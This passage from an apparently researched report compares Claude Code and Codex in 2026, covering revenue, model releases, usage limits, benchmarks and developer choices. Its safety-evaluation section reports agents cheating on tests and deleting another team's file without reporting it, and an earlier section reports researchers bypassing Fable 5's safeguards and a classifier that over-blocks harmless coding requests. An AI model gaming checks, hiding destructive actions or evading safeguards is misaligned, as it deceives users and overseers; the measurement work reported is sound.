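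The steep rise in the spring was probably real. At more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled in the first half of the year and the number of active users tripled, so total spending rose more than sixfold. TickerTrends' June figure is about 11 times the level at the end of 2025, but it also includes customers who joined in between.

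Dividing each month's approximate run-rate by twelve and adding the results gives revenue of about $4 billion for the first half of 2026. That would be about a quarter of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic reported for the whole company in those six months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

### What the August growth rates measure

TickerTrends estimated that run-rate revenue grew 5.2% for Claude Code and 20.8% for Codex over the four weeks to 10 August. These figures don't measure users, so they can't be used to check OpenAI's claim of 20 million weekly users.

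Nearly all of Claude Code's growth came in the last of the four weeks, when the estimate rose from $14.5 billion to $15.12 billion. A comparison that ended a week earlier would have shown growth of less than 2%.

A bigger problem is that the 20.8% growth rate for Codex may not measure Codex's own growth. TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's run-rate revenue from business customers and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex. This gave $8.83 billion for Codex, which implies about $19.6 billion for all of OpenAI's business sales. If the 45% stayed fixed, the 20.8% is the estimated growth of OpenAI's total business revenue. Codex could have grown much faster, or it could have hardly grown while companies bought more ChatGPT seats.

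The revenue estimate for Codex depends just as heavily on its assumed share of OpenAI's business revenue. A 30% share would put Codex at $5.9 billion and a 60% share at $11.8 billion. Codex would have needed a 77% share to match Claude Code. The method leaves out programmers who pay for their own ChatGPT plan, so it may underestimate Codex somewhat.

Even if both growth rates were right, faster growth would not necessarily close the revenue gap. A product with a $1 billion run-rate that grows 20.8% adds $208 million, while Claude Code added about $740 million by growing 5.2%. A product growing four times as fast as Claude Code narrows the gap only if its revenue is more than a quarter of Claude Code's.

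TickerTrends estimates that Codex's revenue was about half of Claude Code's in mid-July but grew four times as fast, narrowing the gap from about $7.1 billion to $6.3 billion. At those rates, Codex would have caught up in late November, but such steady growth is unlikely because OpenAI's total revenue stopped growing about two months earlier.

TickerTrends has a mixed record of estimating revenue for OpenAI as a whole. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) put OpenAI's run-rate at $50.4 billion on 24 September, close to the $50 billion that journalists later reported. Its estimate for 25 November, $56.25 billion, was about an eighth too high, although it correctly showed that growth had almost stopped. An estimate for Codex could easily be less accurate, because it also requires an assumption about Codex's share.

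### Why Codex's revenue is hard to separate

Sacra has made the only other estimate of Codex's revenue, a run-rate of $1 billion in January. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* repeats this estimate alongside the $2.5 billion for Claude Code in February. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI's managers have named Codex as an important cause of the company's recent growth, without giving an amount.

OpenAI would have to choose an accounting rule to calculate Codex's revenue. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, asks it for recipes most evenings and uses Codex on Saturdays to maintain a website. OpenAI receives one payment for both uses. It could assign part of the $20 to Codex based on the time the customer spent using it, the amount of text the model produced there, or the chance that the customer would cancel without it.

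These rules can give very different answers. Using Johnston and colleagues' figures, OpenAI could justify assigning Codex 17% of its business subscriptions, based on the share of people who used it, or 63%, based on its share of the output. TickerTrends' estimate of 45% is between the two, which makes it a reasonable guess but doesn't confirm it.

Some Codex revenue is easy to count, such as payments for the Codex-only seats that OpenAI bills by use. Revenue is harder to attribute when a subscription includes both a coding agent and a chatbot, as some from OpenAI and Anthropic do. For its February figure, Anthropic must have either divided the revenue from these subscriptions somehow or left it out.

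### Coding revenue in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic added third-quarter results to its October prospectus in an amendment on 2 November. Neither Sacra's *Anthropic*, a detailed profile based on both documents, nor Rijo's account of what the prospectus says about Claude Code gives a revenue figure for the product. Anthropic seems not to have officially updated the February number. In September, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* still quoted it and called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth.

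The filing does divide revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of the total, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Claude Code contributes to both, because an individual may use it through a $20 subscription while a large company pays for each piece of text its agents process.

Anthropic also earns money from coding that doesn't count as Claude Code revenue. Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot sell coding tools that compete with Claude Code, but they pay Anthropic when their users run Claude in those tools. 虎嗅网 describes model sales to such companies and other businesses as Anthropic's main source of income, larger than Claude Code.

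Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months, though none exceeded 10%. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter. The 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 in the year to September contributed 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest, an average of about $230 each.

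In June, PitchBook warned that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if coding at large companies stopped growing or split among specialised tools. Having a broad range of customers only partly protects Anthropic from this risk, since many of them may be buying Claude for coding.

Computing is the main cost of serving these customers. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) calculated that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Claude Code's profit is even harder to estimate than its revenue because these costs include training new models as well as running them, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by product.

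### The two companies' totals

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring. The OpenAI figures below come from press reports, and two of them are calculated from reported growth rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion (calculated) |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion (calculated) |

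The totals are not directly comparable because the companies record sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

This difference caused some confusion in the autumn. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's run-rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had raised the number for investors to match Anthropic's method, and that the run-rate by its own method was $50 billion. If the same 40% increase applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion, still below Anthropic's $17 billion.

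OpenAI nevertheless did better with business customers that summer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). Anthropic's total revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Claude models compared less well with competing models. Price cuts also cost Anthropic an estimated $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%.

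OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and 20% below its target, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Insiders blamed the weak reception of the GPT-6.2 model, an explanation that also appears in the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $65 billion in July to about $80 billion at the end of October, by Sacra's estimate.

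We can roughly estimate Codex's autumn revenue from the summer's growth. OpenAI's business revenue had already grown by about half when TickerTrends estimated it at $19.6 billion in August. If it doubled over the whole quarter, it would have reached about $26 billion by the end of September, and a 45% share would put Codex near $12 billion, below Claude Code's estimated level in August. Codex could have overtaken Claude Code by December only if it had taken a much larger share of OpenAI's business revenue or if Claude Code had shrunk.

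### How a product can have more users and less revenue

Many of OpenAI's 35 million weekly agent users may have added nothing to its revenue. Codex comes with every ChatGPT plan, so more use raises OpenAI's computing costs but brings in extra money only if someone upgrades, buys additional use or stays subscribed for longer.

A company that pays by use spends more as its programmers give agents longer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls to repair a program, and its prompt averages 50,000 tokens. The harness sends the prompt again after every call, so the model reads 10 million tokens, which would cost $40 at full price. The actual cost would be lower because Anthropic charges less for text the model has recently processed, but several such tasks a day can still cost far more than a $20 subscription.

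Claude Code's users seem to use it a lot, averaging about 20 hours a week according to Anthropic research from June cited by 虎嗅网. By contrast, Rijo reported that, according to the prospectus, Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Large companies' spending on Claude therefore seems to depend heavily on programmers.

In an extreme case reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. If the story is accurate, that customer paid as much that month as 25 million people on $20 subscriptions. Such bills give customers a strong reason to set limits or switch to cheaper models, so revenue from heavy use can disappear faster than revenue from millions of small subscriptions.

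OpenAI has many of those subscriptions. According to a December article by 虎嗅网, it announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, while its run-rate revenue remained flat.

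## Why did developers choose one tool over the other, or use both?

Developers who compared Codex and Claude Code in 2026 gave different reasons for preferring one, and some applied for only a few weeks. Neither company seems to have had the better coding model for long, and in July both changed their usage limits every few days. Some people paid for both tools because the basic plans cost the same and one agent can convert the instructions written for the other.

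### Competing models

The two companies often released models within days or weeks of each other. In the first week of February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. They then competed in television adverts, as Goldman (2026) described in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*. Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plan to show ads in ChatGPT, and OpenAI promoted Codex as a way for anyone to build things.

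| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Available by 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| June and July | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | GPT-5.6 (9 July) |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 (by 2 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| Current in December | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) |

OpenAI and Anthropic each sell several models. Fable is Anthropic's most capable widely available line, above Opus and Sonnet. OpenAI's recent models include Astra, Sol and Luna.

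Just before OpenAI announced the Ona deal, its GPT-5.5 model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one independent measure. On 7 June, the two models scored 59.1 and 56.7 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026).

Fable 5 came out two days later. It solved 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, while GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. These are probably the companies' own launch figures. Fable 5 scored 161 on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI, only two points more than GPT-5.5 Pro.

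### Why Fable 5 was unavailable in June

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, the day after OpenAI announced the Ona deal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

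The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested, including GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

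The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. A developer who chose Claude Code for its best model could therefore get a weaker one for part of the work.

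This substitution also made Fable 5 difficult to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model before its suspension because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench test, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

### Independent coding results in the autumn

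Claude did better than OpenAI's models in tests published on 2 September by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both scored 92%, Fable 5 scored 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84%. Fable 5.1 cost about half as much to run as Fable 5 and was about as fast as Sol. The project ran each task only three times, so small differences mean little, but the eight-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Sol is more noteworthy.

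For one task in the Rails tests, the models had to repair flaws listed in what looked like a security report. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every flaw. Anthropic seems to have made the model less likely to mistake ordinary repairs for dangerous requests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, which made the comparison with Sol out of date. The Next Web reported the company's claim under the headline *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Both companies have since replaced the models that were compared, so the September results don't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better at programming.

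Artificial Analysis now has a separate index for coding agents, which tests each model together with its harness. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the November version gives equal weight to three sets of tasks: 132 changes to real open-source projects, graded on whether a maintainer would accept them; 66 terminal tasks; and 124 questions about how a code base works.

The index is a poor record of who led during the year because Artificial Analysis has revised it seven times since May, often replacing the tasks or changing the grading. Artificial Analysis also gives zero to an attempt that ends in a safety refusal, but grades an attempt normally if another model takes over and finishes it. Some of a Fable model's score could therefore come from work done by Opus.

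Many developers don't use the top models. *Claude Code or Codex?* (Imoh, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Code used Opus 5.5 by default and Codex used GPT-6 Sol. A comparison of Fable and Astra is therefore a poor guide to the experience of someone who never changes the default.

### The July contest over limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in paid Claude plans until 22 June, but the suspension covered most of that period. When the model returned on 1 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on it until 7 July. After that, they would have to buy credits to use it.

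Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July on the day it was due to end. 凤凰网 pointed out that OpenAI was rumoured to be releasing GPT-5.6 that same day. OpenAI released it on 9 July, and that evening Anthropic reset everyone's five-hour and weekly limits. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, replied publicly that he could smell fear.

OpenAI then began resetting usage limits at each new million users, as it had promised. At 6 million, it also suspended the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers. At 7 million, it gave users a reset they could save for later, and it reset the limits again at 8 and 9 million. If each reset restored a full weekly allowance, a Plus subscriber who used all four would have had five weeks' allowance in about a week. In April, five times the Plus allowance had cost $100 a month.

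Suspending the five-hour limit let people use their weekly allowance faster but did not increase it. Codex and ChatGPT Work shared that allowance, and 董 noted that Sol Ultra, a setting that runs several agents together, could use it up very quickly.

OpenAI struggled to keep up with demand. Within 48 hours of the launch, traffic was about twice its previous peak. On 12 July, Sottiaux said the team had made the service more efficient, giving each subscriber about 10% more capacity, and had reversed an experimental change to how hard the model reasoned. It had also fixed a fault that made the highest setting use too many agents.

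OpenAI also cut Codex's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Sottiaux said the larger window had caused unexpected charges. With the smaller one, Codex would have to shorten the history of a long task sooner. Some saw the cut as a hidden downgrade, while others liked that Sottiaux had explained it. In October, Imoh put the window of GPT-6 Sol, a next-generation model, at 1.05 million tokens.

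Anthropic extended the Fable 5 offer again, to 19 July, and gave Claude Code users weekly limits 50% above normal. Sources disagree on whether this was a response to OpenAI's user numbers. 董 wrote that Anthropic made both changes within hours of OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users. 凤凰网 reported that the extension came before the announcement of 6 million, and that users already had the extra 50%, which Anthropic was keeping.

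凤凰网's order is more likely, because 董's own outlet ran a headline about the extension on the morning of 13 July in Beijing (the evening of 12 July in San Francisco), and OpenAI reached 7 million on about 13 July. Anthropic was probably responding to the new model, as it seems to have done on 7 July, rather than to a particular milestone.

The companies also competed over who treated customers better. When Anthropic published a video about asking hard questions, Altman joked that asking them was fine if Anthropic thought you were good enough not to be downgraded. He appears to have been referring to the limits on who could use Claude's best models and when.

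On 15 July, Sottiaux offered $100 in Codex credits to the first 10,000 people who told OpenAI what they liked about GPT-5.6 Sol or why they had switched to it. Praise for Sol from the following days is weak evidence of what developers thought, because some of them were hoping to get the credits.

The generous limits probably helped Codex gain users, but it's hard to tell how much, because the new model and ChatGPT Work came out in the same week.

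### Plans and prices at the end of the year

The prices below come from VibeTested's *Best terminal coding agent* (2026), which checked Anthropic's on 2 November and OpenAI's on 10 November. They are monthly prices without the discount for paying annually.

| Price | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No plan | Free, with GPT-6 Luna in the desktop app |
| $8 | No plan | Go, with GPT-6 Luna in the desktop app |
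| $20 | Pro | Plus |
| $100 | Max, with five times Pro's usage | Pro |
| $200 | Ultra, with ten times Pro's weekly usage | Pro, higher tier |
| $500 | No plan | Pro, highest tier |
| Small businesses, per person | $25 or $125 | $25 |

In February, Altman said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". The prices support this only for the cheapest plans, where OpenAI has a free plan and an $8 plan. A developer who needs an agent every day will probably pay at least $20 to either company.

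The five-hour limit now matters mainly on the cheaper plans. Anthropic has removed it for verified accounts on Ultra, and Imoh reported in October that OpenAI's Pro plan didn't have one. People on the $20 plans can still reach the limit in the middle of an afternoon.

Customers who pay by use need to know what a task costs, and tests of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting answers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* compared several:

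- Artificial Analysis found that an average task on its general intelligence test cost $3.76 with Fable 5.1 and $1.67 with Astra, because Astra needed far fewer tokens.
- MindStudio gave both models eight short coding tasks and four larger app-building projects. Astra cost $198 and Fable 5.1 cost $113, and MindStudio preferred Fable's results on the larger projects.
- DataCamp calculated the cost of reading the same 100,000 tokens back 1,000 times, and got $201 for Astra and $126 for Fable 5.1.

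The DataCamp calculation may help explain MindStudio's result, because the model rereads a lot of text when an agent builds an app. But the number of steps also varies, and a company would learn more from trying both agents on its own work than from the price lists.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that its cost figures use pay-by-token prices, while many people use coding agents through a subscription and so don't pay these costs directly.

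### One bug, two agents

Gradle, which makes a tool for building software, ran a small controlled comparison on 7 September. Links in its documentation led to pages about Java 21 instead of Java 17. Gradle gave the bug to Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with the same prompt, copy of the code, and limits on time, turns and tokens.

| | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
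|---|---|---|
| Result | Passed | Passed |
| Time | 14 minutes 21 seconds | 12 minutes 3 seconds |
| Cost | $4.34 | $3.54 |
| Tokens used in total | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| Lines in the fix | 13 | 3 |
| New test | Yes | No |

Codex found the repository setting that controlled the Java version and connected it to the part that needed it. It compiled the code and checked one of the links. Claude Code first looked up how the documentation program chose its Java version. It then built a small separate project to reproduce the bug, tried the fix there and wrote a test to catch the bug if it came back.

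Gradle's reviewer would merge Claude's fix and send Codex's back. Codex had written no test, and its three-line change would also affect any section later added to the documentation, with no comment explaining this. An AI judge had passed both fixes, so the pass marks did not reflect this difference.

This was one run of each agent on one bug, and Gradle warned that another run could turn out differently. The agents also had different tools, so the result can't be credited to the models alone. Claude Code came with a tool for fetching web pages, which Fable used to read the documentation program's source code, while Codex did everything through a single tool for running commands.

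### What individual developers said

Lucian Ghinda, who writes about the programming language Ruby, noticed a similar difference after a week of using Codex more than Claude. He wrote in *Quick impressions* (Ghinda, 2026) that Claude guesses what the user might want and does it, while Codex does what it is told and stops at the first sign that it might be finished.

Unlike Gradle, Ghinda often preferred shorter, simpler output. Codex wrote fewer comments and simpler code, although Claude's more complex version handled more cases. Codex made its main changes faster but then spent so long on tests and review that it saved no time overall. It also got the relationship between several branches of code wrong and produced a proposal with more than 4,000 added lines. These are one person's impressions from August, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

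Chris Kenst, a manager who also programs, used both tools in December. In *My AI Tooling Stack*, Kenst (2026) estimated that about 70% of the AI-assisted work at the office went to Claude and 30% to ChatGPT and Codex. Kenst used Claude for most of the reporting and analysis, and Codex for second opinions and some coding. Kenst found Codex's interface simpler but a bit slower on Windows.

At home, Kenst used only Codex, on the $20 plan, and often directed it from a phone. Kenst occasionally had trouble with the plan's five-hour limit, but rarely with the weekly limit. Kenst used Claude at work after moving to a new employer and adopting its tools, so this isn't evidence that Kenst thought Claude was better for that work.

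Imoh recommended Claude Code for hands-on work in the terminal and Codex for tasks that run in the background or in parallel. By then each product could do both kinds of work, so the advice is about which one felt more natural for each. Imoh also listed a firmer difference. Codex's terminal program is open source, so developers can inspect and modify it, while Claude Code's is not open source.

OpenAI annoyed some users of Codex by moving it into the ChatGPT app. On 10 July Theo Browne, who created a popular set of tools for building websites, called the change a terrible idea. Other users complained that they now had to choose between Codex and ChatGPT Work, which could do many of the same things. Sottiaux defended the aim of a single interface and promised more updates for developers.

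### How often the agents cheat

A developer who leaves an agent alone for hours needs to trust how it gets its results. In the online shop, for example, an agent could make the failing test pass by changing the expected price from €27 to €30, leaving the customer without the discount.

The security start-up Gray Swan measured this sort of cheating in 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

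The scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan keeps its test material private so that models can't learn it in training.

Astra's score is about a fifth of Fable's, but the real difference could be much smaller. Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Fable 5.2's is probably similar. The two companies together had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan paid for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

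An earlier test had the opposite order. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of cybersecurity runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute used different tasks and older models, so both results can be right. Rates can also change quickly between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

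Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December, so its results couldn't have influenced which tool developers chose earlier in the year. They may matter more in 2027, especially to companies that let agents work without supervision.

### The cost of switching

Developers can switch between the two agents without moving their code, because both work on ordinary files and repositories. Personal instructions take more effort to move. Ghinda had turned some Claude sessions into skills, which are reusable instructions for particular jobs, but had not copied all of them to Codex. The solution was to ask Codex to convert the skills in the Claude folder.

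Habits are harder to transfer between tools than written instructions. When something urgent broke, Ghinda still opened Claude because it was familiar, but did not claim it was better. Drawing on earlier sessions, Claude also handled the task-tracking program Jira the way Ghinda wanted, while Codex kept switching between the browser and the terminal. A newcomer to either tool will probably lose some time to problems like these, even if all the written instructions carry over.

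Developers can avoid much of this cost by keeping both. Two $20 subscriptions cost $40 a month, much less than the $100 for either company's next plan. The second subscription adds less capacity than the $100 plan, but it comes with its own limits and a different model to check the first model's work. Kenst divided work between the two partly so that reaching one limit wouldn't stop all work.

It isn't clear how many developers use both tools. Kenst, Ghinda and Imoh may not be typical, because people who write comparisons are more likely than most to have tried both. Anyone who uses both in the same week counts as an active user at each company, so Codex can gain a user without Claude Code losing one.

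## Was OpenAI trying to catch up with Claude when it bought Ona?

OpenAI was probably trying to catch up with Anthropic among large corporate customers when it agreed to buy Ona. In the spring of 2026, more businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI, and far more programmers used Claude Code at work than Codex. But OpenAI wasn't copying a finished Anthropic product, because neither company yet had a managed way to run its coding agent inside a bank's own cloud. OpenAI also had other reasons to want Ona, most of them compatible with catching up.

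### Clubic's argument

The headline of Mathilde Rochefort's Clubic article on the deal begins with "The war of agents" and continues, "OpenAI makes another acquisition to catch up with Claude... Is it too late?" Rochefort described Ona's product accurately, apart from the slip about 2 million "customers".

Rochefort wrote that Claude Code had become the standard tool for coding and had captured a large share of professional use, under a subheading that described Claude as unstoppable. Rochefort thought Anthropic's lead was even clearer in agentic AI, where the software carries out whole tasks, and gave Cowork as the example.

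The headline's explanation of the deal needs three facts and an inference:

1. Claude was ahead of Codex in professional use.
2. Codex lacked something that Claude had.
3. Ona could supply it.
4. OpenAI therefore bought Ona to close the gap.

The inference could fail even if all three facts are right, because OpenAI might have wanted the same technology for another reason.

### How others read the deal

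Techzine came closest to Rochefort's view. It wrote that Anthropic dominated long-running agent work inside large companies and that OpenAI felt it had to strike back by hiring talent and buying technology. 杨 assumed nearly the opposite, that OpenAI was consolidating its position and protecting a technological lead. The two articles relied on different measures, with 杨 citing the growth in Codex's weekly users and Techzine writing about business customers.

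Other outlets emphasized the rivalry less. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to acquire cloud platform Ona to support AI agents* (2026) called the deal part of an effort to make OpenAI's technology more useful for businesses. Hale's *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex* (2026) and SiliconANGLE focused on longer tasks.

CIO's *OpenAI buys Ona to help rein in AI agents* (2026) reported the views of several analysts, most of whom mentioned Anthropic. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy said OpenAI had given up a lot of ground to Claude Code. Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group thought OpenAI might be falling behind. Tom Findling, who runs the security company Conifers.ai, thought OpenAI wanted Codex to be ready for large companies before Anthropic got too far ahead. The research firm Gartner wrote that the purchase "appears to be OpenAI's response" to the self-hosted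 sandboxes that Anthropic had launched in May.

These people commented within a day of the announcement, and none claimed to know what OpenAI's managers had discussed. Some of the framing was already common. In March, LexisNexis' *OpenAI to buy Python toolmaker and revamp ChatGPT* (2026) had described the Astral purchase as an attempt to strengthen OpenAI against Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the Ona deal.

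### Was Claude ahead in June?

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's index of business customers in April, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's share had been about 8%, VentureBeat reported, and OpenAI's had peaked at around 36.5% in mid-2025. OpenAI had lost about four percentage points from its peak while Anthropic gained more than 26, so most of Anthropic's growth hadn't come from OpenAI's losses.

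Attracting new customers was a bigger problem for OpenAI. By February, when businesses buying AI for the first time chose between the two companies, about 70% were choosing Anthropic.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warned in the newsletter econlab against calling Anthropic the definitive leader, citing Claude's recent outages and usage limits. Kharazian added in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost very little.

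Surveys of programmers are a better guide to the use of coding tools than Ramp's index, which also includes payments for chatbots. In April, JetBrains (2026), which makes code editors, published a survey it had conducted in January. It found that 29% of professional developers used GitHub Copilot at work, while 18% used Claude Code and 18% used the code editor Cursor, according to VibecodedThis' *JetBrains* (2026). By those figures, which were public when Rochefort wrote, calling Claude Code "the reference" slightly overstated its position.

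The next survey supports Rochefort. JetBrains' *AI coding agents* (2026) reported in August that 39% of developers used Claude Code at work between May and July, about twice as many as used Copilot. Codex had reached 16%, up from 3% in January, according to Bogdanov in *AI Coding Agents*.

In January, Claude Code had six times as many users at work as Codex. Around the time of the deal, it had about two and a half times as many, though its lead had grown from 15 to 23 percentage points. Codex was already growing at a faster rate, from a much smaller base, before OpenAI owned Ona.

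OpenAI also had some standing with large companies. On 22 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that Gartner had named it a Leader in the Magic Quadrant for enterprise coding agents, a ranking that companies consult before they buy. Gartner can name several suppliers as Leaders at once, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that Claude Code was ahead.

Rochefort's claim about Cowork is harder to check. Anthropic was clearly ahead in offering a separate product for office work, since ChatGPT Work had not come out yet. But Anthropic had not published a user count for Cowork, and many people were already using Codex for office work.

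### What was Codex missing?

Codex could already run tasks in OpenAI's cloud and on machines that developers set up themselves, but it lacked a managed way to run inside a customer's cloud for thousands of developers, with permissions, credentials and logs for every agent. Findling similarly said in CIO that OpenAI didn't need help making Codex better at writing code, and that Ona supplied "some of that missing plumbing". Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC also thought Ona's secure environments went beyond what OpenAI had, but admitted not knowing how good the technology was.

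Claude had only part of this in June. Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes worked with agents that customers built themselves, not with Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* also noted that Anthropic kept the orchestration on its own servers. This wasn't a disadvantage for Anthropic, because OpenAI planned to divide the work the same way after buying Ona.

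Most of the customers Anthropic named at the launch were building software products. Clay, which makes software for sales teams, ran its agent in sandboxes from Daytona. Rogo, an AI platform for finance, was building an analyst agent on Vercel's sandboxes. These companies rented sandboxes from specialist providers, whereas banks and drug companies were already using Ona to run agents inside their own cloud accounts.

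So OpenAI was behind Anthropic in business customers but hardly behind in this technology. If it could connect Codex to Ona quickly, it would have a more complete product for cautious companies than Anthropic did. The headline is therefore right about customers, but misleading if it suggests that Claude Code already had what OpenAI was buying.

### Did Anthropic's May launch prompt the purchase?

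Gartner's version of the argument is the easiest to test, because it depends on dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI launches Frontier, its platform for companies' agents |
| 9 March | OpenAI announces the Promptfoo purchase |
| About 11 March | Landgraf is not yet thinking of selling Ona |
| 8 April | Anthropic opens Managed Agents to the public |
| 13 May | Altman offers free Codex use to companies that switch |
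| 19 May | Anthropic launches self-hosted sandboxes |
| 8 June | OpenAI confidentially files for a share sale |
| 11 June | OpenAI announces the Ona deal |

If OpenAI approached Ona only after seeing Anthropic's sandboxes, the two companies had 23 days to agree on a price, review Ona's code and contracts, and sign. That is possible but quick for a company with 79 employees and a bank among its customers. Landgraf's account of his conversations with OpenAI also suggests a longer process, though it doesn't say when they began.

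Well before May, OpenAI was interested in making agents safe to use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026) reported that Frontier was meant to give each agent suitable guardrails and access to data. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) described the Promptfoo purchase as part of a push to help corporate customers reduce the risks of using AI. In an interview with Fortune (2026) in early March, Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said coding agents could reach billions of people if OpenAI managed to "sandbox it properly and make it safe for non-technical users". He was talking about ordinary users rather than banks' private clouds, so the interview is only indirect evidence of interest in a company like Ona.

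Anthropic's launch may have made OpenAI hurry, but it probably didn't start the talks. This weakens Gartner's explanation more than Rochefort's, because OpenAI had known for months that Anthropic was doing well with businesses.

The best evidence that OpenAI wanted to win customers from its rivals is the offer Altman made on 13 May, four weeks before the Ona announcement. Any company that switched to Codex would get two months of free use, according to Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026), which noted that the offer followed reports of Anthropic raising its prices. Axios also reported Anthropic's lead in the Ramp index that day. OpenAI was willing to give up revenue to attract the kind of customer that Ona could also help it win.

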